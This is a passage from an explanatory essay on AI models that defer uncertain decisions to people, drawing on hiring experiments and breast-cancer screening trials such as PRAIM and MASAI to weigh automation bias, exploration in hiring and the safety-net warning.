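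People may also follow a recommendation to save effort. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that the better an AI is, the less reason people have to pay attention. In an invented example, a recruiter reads applications carefully only if doing so raises her accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, careful reading would bring her to 88%, a gain of 13 points, so she reads. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, careful reading would bring her to 92%, a gain of only 7 points, so she copies the recommendation and is right 85% of the time, less often than with the worse AI.

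To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and gave a random subset of them algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters had to judge candidates' mathematical ability, according to the business scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Jason Collins (2024) quotes on his blog. Big Think reports that recruiters with a higher-quality AI did worse than those with a lower-quality one. Those with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each CV, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice, whereas the others got better at using their AI.

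When the model defers on a file, the recruiter has no recommendation to copy. If Dell'Acqua is right about effort, this is an advantage that would not show up in accuracy figures from old records. But a recruiter who has spent the morning approving a good model's recommendations may then have to judge the hardest files of the day with little practice on the easy ones. A firm could guard against this by also hiding the recommendation on a random sample of ordinary files, which would keep recruiters reading and show how well they judge on their own.

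### What withholding a recommendation would change

Withholding a recommendation removes the model's influence on that decision but not the recruiter's own bias. The effect on overall results depends on how many recommendations the system withholds. Suppose recruiters compare pairs of equally suitable candidates, one from group A and one from group B, and a biased model always recommends the candidate from group A. The recruiters choose that candidate 54% of the time on their own and 70% of the time when they see the recommendation. If the system withholds a fifth of its recommendations at random, they choose the group A candidate in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 54% ≈ 67% of pairs. Most of the bias remains because the recruiters still see most of the recommendations.

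A real system would withhold the recommendations it was unsure of, and these may include very few of the ones affected by a learned prejudice. If the model is fairer than the recruiters, withholding its recommendations makes the outcome less fair.

An employer therefore needs to know its recruiters' biases as well as its model's. It could test the recruiters with pairs of equally good CVs that differ only in signs of gender or race, like those Castleman and colleagues gave to language models. Small biases take many choices to detect. If recruiters chose one group 54% of the time, the employer would need about 1,200 independent choices, for example 60 pairs from each of 20 recruiters, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. If they chose one group 60% of the time, it would need only about 200.

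Such a test would still not show how recruiters react to a deferral. Peng and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre compared people who saw recommendations with people who saw none, and neither experiment included a system that gave recommendations on some candidates and withheld them on others. The participants who saw no recommendations judged ordinary candidates and had no reason to think that a model had found any of them difficult. Their decisions are good evidence of how a recruiter decides alone, but not of how one decides when they know that a model has deferred the file.

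An experiment that tested deferral in hiring would need recruiters to judge the same difficult files under at least three conditions: with the model's recommendation, with a message that the model had deferred, and with neither. The files would also need known outcomes. If the message raised wrongful rejections from 31% to 42%, the same increase as in the clinicians' missed treatments, the researchers would need about 300 independent judgements of suitable candidates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more if each recruiter judged several files, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

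## Evidence from real hiring

The experiments described so far did not lead to any real hires. Employers' records cover real candidates and sometimes show how long the people they hired stayed. The best-known study of such records is about managers who overruled a test, not a model that hands cases to people. Whether its lesson applies to deferral depends on who or what picks the cases that people decide.

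### Managers who overrule a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers can't name the job, but they compare it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work. Turnover is a constant problem in this sector. The median worker stayed 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

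At first, HR managers chose people based on CVs and interviews. The firms then bought an online test with questions about computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations that come up in the job. An algorithm turned the answers into a colour: green for high potential (48% of candidates), yellow for moderate (32%) and red for low (20%). The firms encouraged managers to take the colour into account but let them hire whomever they preferred.

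The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it while controlling for fixed differences between locations and for changes over time. The test increased the time people stayed by just over 25% and the share who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points.

To find out whether managers improved on the test when they overruled it, the researchers counted exceptions. An exception is a pair of candidates in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour and not the one with the better colour. The number of such pairs in a pool is

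(yellows hired × greens not hired) + (reds hired × greens and yellows not hired).

The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible for that pool. Suppose ten greens, six yellows and four reds apply for four jobs. A manager who hires three greens and one yellow makes seven exceptions, because she hires the yellow ahead of the seven remaining greens. The largest possible number is 64, from hiring all four reds ahead of the other 16 people, so her rate is 7/64, or 11%. If she instead hires two greens, one yellow and one red, she hires the yellow ahead of eight greens and the red ahead of eight greens and five yellows. That makes 21 exceptions, a rate of 33%. The average over nearly 3,700 real pools was 22%.

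Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test also lengthened stays less where exceptions were common, by only about 9% at a location with an exception rate one standard deviation above average.

These managers may have had weaker green candidates, or their green candidates may have turned the job down. The data include hires but not offers, so a yellow hired after every green declined looks like an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

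Some candidates whom a manager passed over one month got a job there in a later month, so the researchers could also compare their length of stay with that of the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be chance. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test didn't measure, the people they hired first should have stayed longer. Evidence on how people fare after a recruiter first passes them over is rare, although this comparison includes only those whom the firm eventually hired.

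Six of the firms recorded output per hour for about 62,000 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, so they do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work.

### Choosing a case and being given one

These managers chose which recommendations to overrule, whereas in deferral the model chooses which cases to hand to people. Their results therefore don't show that people only make things worse once a model has given its view, or that handing them cases is a mistake.

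In an invented example, a model is confident about 80 candidates and right about 72 of them. It is unsure about 20 more and right about 11. A manager would get 13 of those 20 right. She would also overrule the model on ten confident cases that she feels strongly about, but the model is wrong about only two of them. The model alone makes 83 correct decisions. That number falls to 79 if the manager can step in anywhere, but rises to 85 if she decides only the 20 unsure cases. A study of her exceptions would find that they led to worse hires, even though deferring to her on the unsure cases would help.

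Hoffman and colleagues' results loosely fit this picture. Hiring a yellow candidate over a green one did no clear harm, while hiring a red candidate over someone with a better colour did. But yellow means moderate potential, not that the test was unsure, and the managers saw no measure of uncertainty. A researcher who had the score behind each colour could check whether exceptions did less harm when both candidates were close to the same boundary between colours.

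The study compares managers with one another, not each exception with the decision it replaced. A manager who makes a few well-chosen exceptions may still do better than one who makes none. Hoffman and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to all jobs. The workers in the study perform one simple task alone, and the HR managers, who generally don't supervise them, have little chance to discover their own mistakes. A manager's impressions may be more useful in hiring for skilled work.

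The study does provide evidence against letting recruiters decide which scores to ignore. Fügener and colleagues found much the same in classification tasks, where people were poor at judging which cases they could handle better than the AI.

### Recruiters who search beyond the recommendations

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. In the first, recruiters searched the CV database by hand. In the second, an algorithm matched candidates to jobs. In the third, recruiters looked through the algorithm's recommendations before searching for more people themselves.

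Recruiters working by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the algorithm's, and the more they deliberated, the fairer their lists were. But if recruiters chose how long to search, those who took longer may have already cared more about balance. Recruiters and the algorithm together produced the fairest lists. Recruiters made the last decision the study measured, which was whom to contact, except in the scenario where an algorithm alone determined the list. Gender fairness among the people contacted does not show that the firms found better employees.

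In the combined process, the recruiter adds to the algorithm's list rather than taking over part of its work, so the process isn't deferral. One clear advantage is that a recruiter who keeps searching after the recommendations run out can still find the radio officer, even if the model has rejected her with high confidence.

### AI that interviews and people who decide

In other field experiments, an AI system collects new information and a recruiter judges it. This resembles the scheduling exercise suggested for the radio officer, except that every candidate gets the same request.

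*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, with which two of the authors are affiliated. Candidates spent 30 to 40 minutes talking to a language model, which asked follow-up questions and rated each skill on a four-point scale.

In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs completed this interview. Half of them, chosen at random, were assessed by recruiters who saw only the CV and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The other half were assessed by recruiters who also saw the AI's report. Each recruiter chose a shortlist. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without seeing the report or knowing which recruiter had chosen them, and made the final decision.

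Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. There were only 140 finalists, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 candidates for one junior job to a process with or without the AI interview. The difference was 20 points, but with 35 finalists in each group, that could be due to chance.

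The report helped partly because the CVs were so alike, with keyword scores clustered near the maximum. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the skill ratings.

Aka and colleagues also looked at past records of 4,372 candidates to see where the interview was most informative. They trained one model on ordinary information and another that also had the AI's ratings, then measured how well each predicted who passed the final interview. Adding the ratings raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for more experienced ones. The ratings thus helped most for the group whose results were harder to predict from the other information. This supports asking for more evidence when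 a model is unsure, and suggests that an employer could ask only the candidates the model is unsure about.

Sparing people the interview matters because about three-quarters of the invited candidates never completed it. In the second experiment, recruiters could choose these candidates but in practice didn't consider them. Whether candidates completed the interview had little to do with how well they were predicted to do in it. Five months later, even people who had completed it and failed were more likely to have a new job (21%) than those who hadn't completed it (16%). Aka and colleagues infer that requiring the interview partly selects people who are looking harder for work.

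They also describe an experiment by Avery and colleagues (2026) with roughly 3,000 candidates for technology jobs in the United States. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the share who chose to continue their application by about 53%. The drop was largest among women and the best-qualified candidates.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a far larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*. They randomly assigned 70,000 candidates to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were in customer service, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

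Jabarian and Henkel report that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The interviews also led to 18% more people starting work and 17% more still being employed after 30 days. Because the last two figures are nearly the same, people who started after an AI interview seem to have been about as likely to stay a month as those who started without one.

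The candidates didn't seem to mind the AI interviewer. Nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked it, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. These candidates faced an interview either way, so their choice doesn't contradict the high dropout in the other two experiments. They had already passed an initial screening, according to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, so the experiment offers no evidence about people like the radio officer, whom a CV filter would have removed before the interview.

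The arrangement also saves recruiters less time than one might expect. eWeek reports that they took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. A firm that collects more evidence about candidates it is unsure of also needs people to review that evidence.

### Interviewing people because the model is unsure

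An employer can also skip the reviewer and invite candidates with uncertain predictions straight to an interview, so that the model learns from the result. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on the records of a large American company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists.

They treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far wins money now but may never find a better one. Ordinary hiring models have the same limitation, because they choose the candidates with the highest estimates and so learn little about anyone else.

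The method they use, called the upper-confidence-bound rule, adds an exploration bonus to the estimate:

score = estimated probability of being hired + 1.96 × B.

B measures how unlike the training data a candidate is. If x is the list of the candidate's features and x̄ is the average list, then

B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where V adds up how much the training records vary around the average in each feature and combination of features. A difference counts for more in a feature that hardly varies in the records. With a single yes-or-no feature that n people on file share, B is close to 1/√n as long as they are a small part of the records. Halving the bonus therefore takes about four times as many records of such people.

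Suppose a firm has records of 500 people it has interviewed, two of whom were seafarers (the numbers are invented). The only feature is whether someone has worked at sea. The warehouse supervisor and the radio officer are competing for one interview.

| Candidate | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Radio officer, with two seafarers on file | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.79 |
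| A later seafarer, with 50 on file who mostly did badly | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| A later seafarer, with 50 on file who mostly did well | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.06 |

The radio officer gets the interview. The score can be above 1 because it is used only to rank people. After the firm interviews 48 more seafarers, the bonus is smaller and the estimate counts for more. If seafarers turn out to be poor at the job, the next one ranks just below a supervisor with a score of 0.44, whose own bonus has risen slightly. If they turn out to be good at it, the next one gets an interview on merit.

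Unlike Chow's rule, the bonus distinguishes the supervisor from the radio officer, because it depends on how many similar people are on file. But like the detector for unusual inputs, it is also affected by features irrelevant to the job and by how the firm's software has recorded the radio officer's years at sea.

When a classifier uses only one feature, the bonus for a very rare candidate outweighs everything else. Li, Raymond and Bergman used many features, including education, work history, race and gender, and the bonuses differed less. Black and Hispanic candidates received only slightly larger bonuses on average.

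### Outcomes for people the firm never interviewed

The company rejected 95% of candidates based on their CVs. The researchers trained their models on people who applied in 2016 and 2017, then had the models choose from the nearly 40,000 who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. A model often chose someone the firm had never interviewed, so there was no record of how that person would have done, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers dealt with it in three ways, each relying on different assumptions.

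The simplest method looked only at people who had been interviewed. The researchers estimated how strongly recruiters would usually favour each of them and compared this with the models' scores. Where recruiters and the ordinary model disagreed, the firm had hired 17–20% of the model's choices but only 5–8% of the recruiters'. But this comparison would underrate the recruiters if they had already screened out the worst candidates.

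Another approach uses interviewed people to stand in for similar people who didn't get an interview. Suppose a model selects 40 candidates with much the same background, and recruiters interviewed four of them and hired one. Each of the four then counts for ten people, so the firm would have hired an estimated ten of the 40 if it had interviewed them all. This works only if recruiters didn't pick those four for some good reason missing from the data. Li, Raymond and Bergman consider that plausible, because the recruiters never met the candidates and saw much the same standardised information as the models.

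To test this assumption, the researchers relied on the firm's random assignment of candidates to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot good candidates in ways the data don't capture, the strict ones, who let fewer people through, should have ended up with better interviewees, but they didn't. The random assignment also let the researchers identify borderline candidates, who got an interview only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. Among these candidates, those with high model scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores.

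The table shows the results when each method chooses the same number of people. The hiring rates for the two models are estimates from the reweighting approach.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of the candidates were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model cut their share of interviews by more than half, and the exploration bonus more than doubled it, although the rule contained no target for diversity. At these rates, filling 27 posts would take 270 interviews if recruiters chose the candidates, 100 with the bonus and 84 with the ordinary model. The difference of 16 between the last two is a rough measure of how many interviews exploration added over this period.

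Because giving weight to race is legally risky, the researchers also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus. The share of Black and Hispanic candidates then fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9%, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly. The share of Asian candidates rose from 43% to 63%. They had received smaller bonuses because being Asian was common in this pool. Without that feature, their less common studies and careers stood out more.

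These results come from a reconstruction using old records, not a live trial. A model could learn about the candidates it picked only if recruiters had interviewed them. If the bonus favoured 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five, the model learned from only those five, so its estimates stayed uncertain for longer than they would have in real use. Whether a candidate was hired also depended on the opinions of the company's interviewers, who may be prejudiced, and on whether the candidate accepted the offer. The company had performance ratings for only a small number of the people it hired. Among them, high model scores tended to go with good ratings, but the researchers caution that this group may not be typical.

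### An interview or a review

An employer with 20 candidates its model can't classify with confidence could interview them all or send their files to a reviewer. Interviews cost more than reviews, but reviewers make mistakes. With the costs used earlier for Chow's rule (4 for losing a suitable candidate, 1 for a wasted interview and 0.5 for a review), the total costs for the group are as follows.

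| Suitable people among the 20 | Interview all | Review, no errors | Review, 10% errors | Review, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 14.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 17 | 10 | 12.9 | 15.8 |

If eight of the 20 are suitable, a review saves the firm money only when the reviewer is wrong less than about 5% of the time. If only three are suitable, it saves money even when the reviewer is wrong nearly 25% of the time. Review therefore makes more sense for groups that the model rates poorly but with low confidence, and interviews make more sense for groups with an even chance of being suitable.

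These totals leave out what the firm learns. Interviewing all 20 candidates gives it 20 outcomes for retraining. If eight of them are suitable, a reviewer who errs 10% of the time would invite only about eight people, and a model retrained only on the people she chose would become too optimistic about similar candidates. With exploration, candidates also get an ordinary invitation, without a note saying that the model had doubts about them.

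The recruiters' performance at this company further weakens the case for deferral. The firm was no more likely to hire the applicants their usual preferences favoured more strongly, and may have been less likely to. Sending them the uncertain files would add work without improving the choice. But the recruiters had to work quickly, and Li, Raymond and Bergman cite research on software hiring in which the median time spent on a CV was 31 seconds. A recruiter with ten minutes and some knowledge of shipping might do much better with the radio officer's file.

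Exploration has drawbacks that the table doesn't measure. At this company, each interview took skilled employees away from other work. Where the number of interviews is fixed, each candidate interviewed because the model is unsure about them takes the place of someone with a higher estimate, who loses an interview so that the firm can learn. The benefit to unusual candidates may also be temporary. Li, Raymond and Bergman point out that bonuses shrink as records accumulate, so a group keeps its larger share of interviews only if its members do well.

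### Trials that come close to deferral

No model in these studies decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to recruiters. A pilot in Mexico deals with a related kind of doubt, which arises because the data rarely capture how the best worker for a job varies by location. A coffee chain's best barista at an airport, for example, may be very different from its best one in a rural branch. J-PAL's *Combining AI and Human Judgement to Improve Labor Market Matching* describes the pilot with Apli, a company that uses AI to assess candidates for working-class jobs. Over five months, a random subset of hiring managers was to receive reports comparing each candidate with similar and dissimilar current staff.

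Managers still decide on everyone, so the project tests better explanations rather than deferral. It could still show whether managers overrule a model more wisely when they know what its advice is based on. If a manager learned from a report that the firm had no employees like the radio officer, they would know how little the score meant. J-PAL funded the project in its spring 2025 round and lists it as a pilot for a larger trial, with no results yet.

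Chicago Booth describes follow-up work on the 70,000 interviews that treats the choice of interviewer as a design decision and measures the gains to firms and candidates. Because the experiment assigned interviewers at random, researchers can compare how similar candidates did with a person and with a machine. A deferral rule needs the same kind of comparison, although in this experiment the machine only conducts the interview and a recruiter still makes the decision.

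The three-way test of deferral outlined earlier could get its outcomes from final interviews like those in Aka and colleagues' first experiment. A hiring manager who didn't know what the recruiters had been shown would interview the people the recruiters chose and a random sample of those they turned down. The test would need more people than Aka and colleagues' 140 finalists, which were enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points.

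## Evidence from breast-cancer screening

Researchers can test deferral in breast-cancer screening in ways they so far can't in hiring. A national programme takes the same four X-ray views of every woman it screens and follows the same process for reading them. In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. Out of every 1,000 women screened, it recalls about 42, of whom 10 have a biopsy and 6 turn out to have cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

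The programme can also learn about many of the women it wrongly sent home. A cancer diagnosed between one screening and the next is called an interval cancer, and radiologists can go back to the old scan to see whether they missed it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports such a review of 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. The radiologists saw signs of cancer on 37 of the old scans (31%) and none on the other 82. Employers have no such record of the people they reject, because they never see how those people would have done the job (the problem of selective labels).

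### Decision referral on old scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated an arrangement called decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography software and paid for the study.

The model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 and files scans below a lower threshold as normal. A radiologist reads the rest without any hint from the model. If she calls a scan normal but its score is above an upper threshold, the software shows a warning, known as the safety net.

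In the main version, Leibig and colleagues set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of normal scans scored below it. If 100,000 women attend and 600 have cancer, the model would clear about 18 women with cancer and flag nearly 2,000 without it.

The table shows results for 82,851 scans from two sites that supplied no training data. The percentages in brackets are the share of cancers above the lower threshold and the share of normal scans below the upper threshold.

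| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Scans the model correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version (97%, 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, clearing more scans (95%, 99%) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, clearing fewer and warning more (99%, 95%) | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

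The model alone performs worse than the average radiologist, but the main version of decision referral outperforms both because it uses the model only for the scans the model classifies best. The model's AUROC was 0.98 on those scans and 0.95 on all scans.

The simulation assumes that radiologists accept every normal report and every warning. It also counts only cancers that the programme had found, so two radiologists together find 100% by definition. One radiologist missed the extra cancers and the other caught them, so a programme with two readers would have found them anyway.

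A radiologist's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether anyone follows up the women she clears. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 British mammograms, followed women for 39 months. Of the cancers diagnosed by then, the first radiologist had found 44% and Google's AI system 54%. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at screening.

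CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, decides which scans to defer to clinicians by comparing their accuracy with the model's. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the model's score, the clinician's verdict and whether the patient had the disease. A few hundred cases are usually enough, and it never needs the images. CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinician is more accurate at each score, then accepts the model's answer or defers accordingly. In practice, it defers scans with middle scores.

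On a set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with common ways of working, without missing any more cancers. In other simulations, it cut the number of cases that clinicians had to read by two-thirds. Like the simpler form of learning to defer, it uses only the classifier's score to decide when to defer. An employer would struggle to supply the third fact it needs for training, the true outcome of each case. Because all the data were historical, the results also can't show whether a deferral would change clinicians' judgment, as it did for those who withheld more treatments.

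### Three ways of using the score in live screening

Twelve German sites used Vara's system in live screening between July 2021 and February 2023, in a study called PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" and had a safety net for the most suspicious ones. It gave no verdict on the rest. Radiologists still read every scan, so the model advised them where it was confident but made no decisions itself.

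The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard two readings without it. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. If a tenth of scans score 10, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI to choose between one and two readings since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. A hiring firm could similarly use an AI score to decide whether one or two recruiters read each application, and a person would still decide on every candidate.

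A Spanish trial published in March 2026 came much closer to deferral. Its AI also scored scans from 1 to 10, but the system automatically treated those that scored 1 to 7 as normal, and no radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

The table compares the three. The Swedish figures on detection, recalls and workload come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. The Spanish figures on detection and recalls come from *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto).

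| | Germany (PRAIM) | Sweden (MASAI) | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans that no radiologist reads | None | None | About two-thirds |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 with AI, 5.7 without | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without | 15% more with AI |
| Women recalled | 3.7% with AI, 3.8% without | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without (first 80,033 women) | Nearly 15% more with AI |
| Radiologists' workload | No direct comparison | 44% lower | 64% lower |

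### What German radiologists did with the flags

The German comparison depends on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software and could already see in their worklists which scans it had tagged normal. Some read all the "normal" scans in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the others, which left more of the suspicious scans in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this, so they changed their analysis to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

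Before the correction, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the other group had 38.4. Afterwards the figures were 37.4 and 38.3, so the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends on the correction. The increase in detection is more secure because it was visible before the correction too, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other. Several checks supported the method, including a test with a placebo instead of the AI, which found almost no effect. But only random assignment could rule out other differences between the groups.

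Much of the extra detection seems to have come from the safety net. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the total gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second radiologist read each scan and might have caught some. The benefit therefore came largely from scans where the model was confident and the radiologist disagreed, not from leaving uncertain scans to people.

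A hiring platform could copy the safety net by showing the model's high rating of a candidate only after a recruiter rejects them. The recruiter would form her own opinion first, which should reduce automation bias. This wouldn't help the radio officer, whose score of 0.41 is too low to trigger a warning.

The normal tags were nearly always right, as far as anyone could tell at the time. Among the 154,891 scans tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI. But any cancer in a tagged scan that the radiologists also missed would show up only in later diagnoses. Radiologists may also have read the tagged scans less carefully. The median reading time was 16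 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for those without a flag, although easy scans probably take less time to read.

Finding more cancers can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Of the additional 1.0 cancers found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, but the women who have them may be treated anyway.

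### Cancers found between screenings

MASAI's latest results include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (about 82 women compared with 93). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12% reduction, but the true difference could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the upper end of that range is just inside the limit.

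Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The AI figure is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, because interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening or never caused harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those in situ, which suggests that the AI wasn't mainly finding harmless ones. But as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

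Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Together, these results are good evidence that a score can identify cases where a second reader adds little. They don't show that the first reader is unnecessary, because every woman in the trial had one.

### Scans that no radiologist read

The two strategies in the Spanish trial found 252 cancers between them, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The standard strategy found 24 that the AI strategy missed, and the AI strategy found 54 that the standard strategy missed. Eleven of the 24 were on scans that the AI had cleared, so under the AI strategy no radiologist would have looked at them. Most were hard to see.

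A deferral system would normally never reveal these 11 wrongly cleared cases. The researchers could count them because the standard strategy covered the same women. An employer could do something similar by having recruiters read every file for a few months while the system only records which candidates it would have rejected. That would show which of those candidates a recruiter would have invited, though not which would have done well in the job.

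### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, which makes it much easier to clear most of them safely. Only about one in 7,700 of the scans that the German AI tagged as normal led to a cancer diagnosis at the time. In the invented pool of 1,000 candidates, half are suitable, and even with deferral, about one in 23 of the candidates the model rejects is suitable. An employer therefore can't expect to automate two-thirds of its rejections with as few mistakes.

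A woman whose cancer is missed may also get another chance at diagnosis. She can see a doctor if she notices a lump, and the programme will invite her again, usually after about two years. A rejected candidate rarely hears from the employer again, and the job goes to someone else.

Conditions change in both fields, but more in hiring. In a trial deployment of Google's system at 12 British sites, the threshold had to change because of differences in the data, even though the task was the same. In hiring, the task itself changes with each job description.

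The most basic difference between screening and hiring is what counts as a right answer. A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer, whatever the radiologist thought, even if it can't always show whether the cancer would have harmed her. Whether the radio officer is suitable depends partly on what the employer wants. One logistics firm might value someone who stays calm in an emergency, while another might want someone who already knows its software. The two firms could judge the same person differently and both be right, so more data would not settle which standard a model should learn.

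Radiologists also learn from outcomes. They see biopsy results for the women they recall, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* mentions that the UK programme has criteria for reviewing interval cancers, one of which is "satisfactory with learning points". A hospital that defers a scan therefore sends it to someone whose judgement has been tested against outcomes. Recruiters seldom get this kind of feedback. To provide it, an employer would have to interview some of the people its recruiters rejected and tell the recruiters the results.

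## Lawsuits, product documents and legal duties in hiring

Outsiders rely mainly on audits, independent tests and court filings to learn how commercial screening products treat candidates. These sources show fairly well how a program scores a CV, but reveal little about what it does when the score is unreliable.

### What the products do with a doubtful candidate

Eightfold AI sells a model that compares people with a job and gives each person a match score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an independent audit, describes this scale but mentions neither a "not sure" result nor a measure of confidence. The model could still have either, since the auditors were checking for bias. Recruiters can "calibrate" a job, but this setting changes the scores and is not calibration in the statistical sense.

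According to Eightfold's documentation, which BABL AI quotes, the model "is not an automated decision-making tool", and recruiters can look at candidates in any order. If the radio officer got a low score, anyone who scrolled down could still open her file, but deferral would require someone to open it.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes tests of two other products, Talenteria and Manatal, in early 2026. The campaign group sent the same CV to ten identical listings for a legal officer, and Talenteria's scores for it ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The testers then set a threshold of 6, below which the program was supposed to reject candidates. The program left three candidates for the legal job uncategorised, two who scored below 6 and one who scored 7. This looks a little like deferral, but the program gave no reason and it may have been a fault. For a technologist's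 job, it rejected two candidates who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

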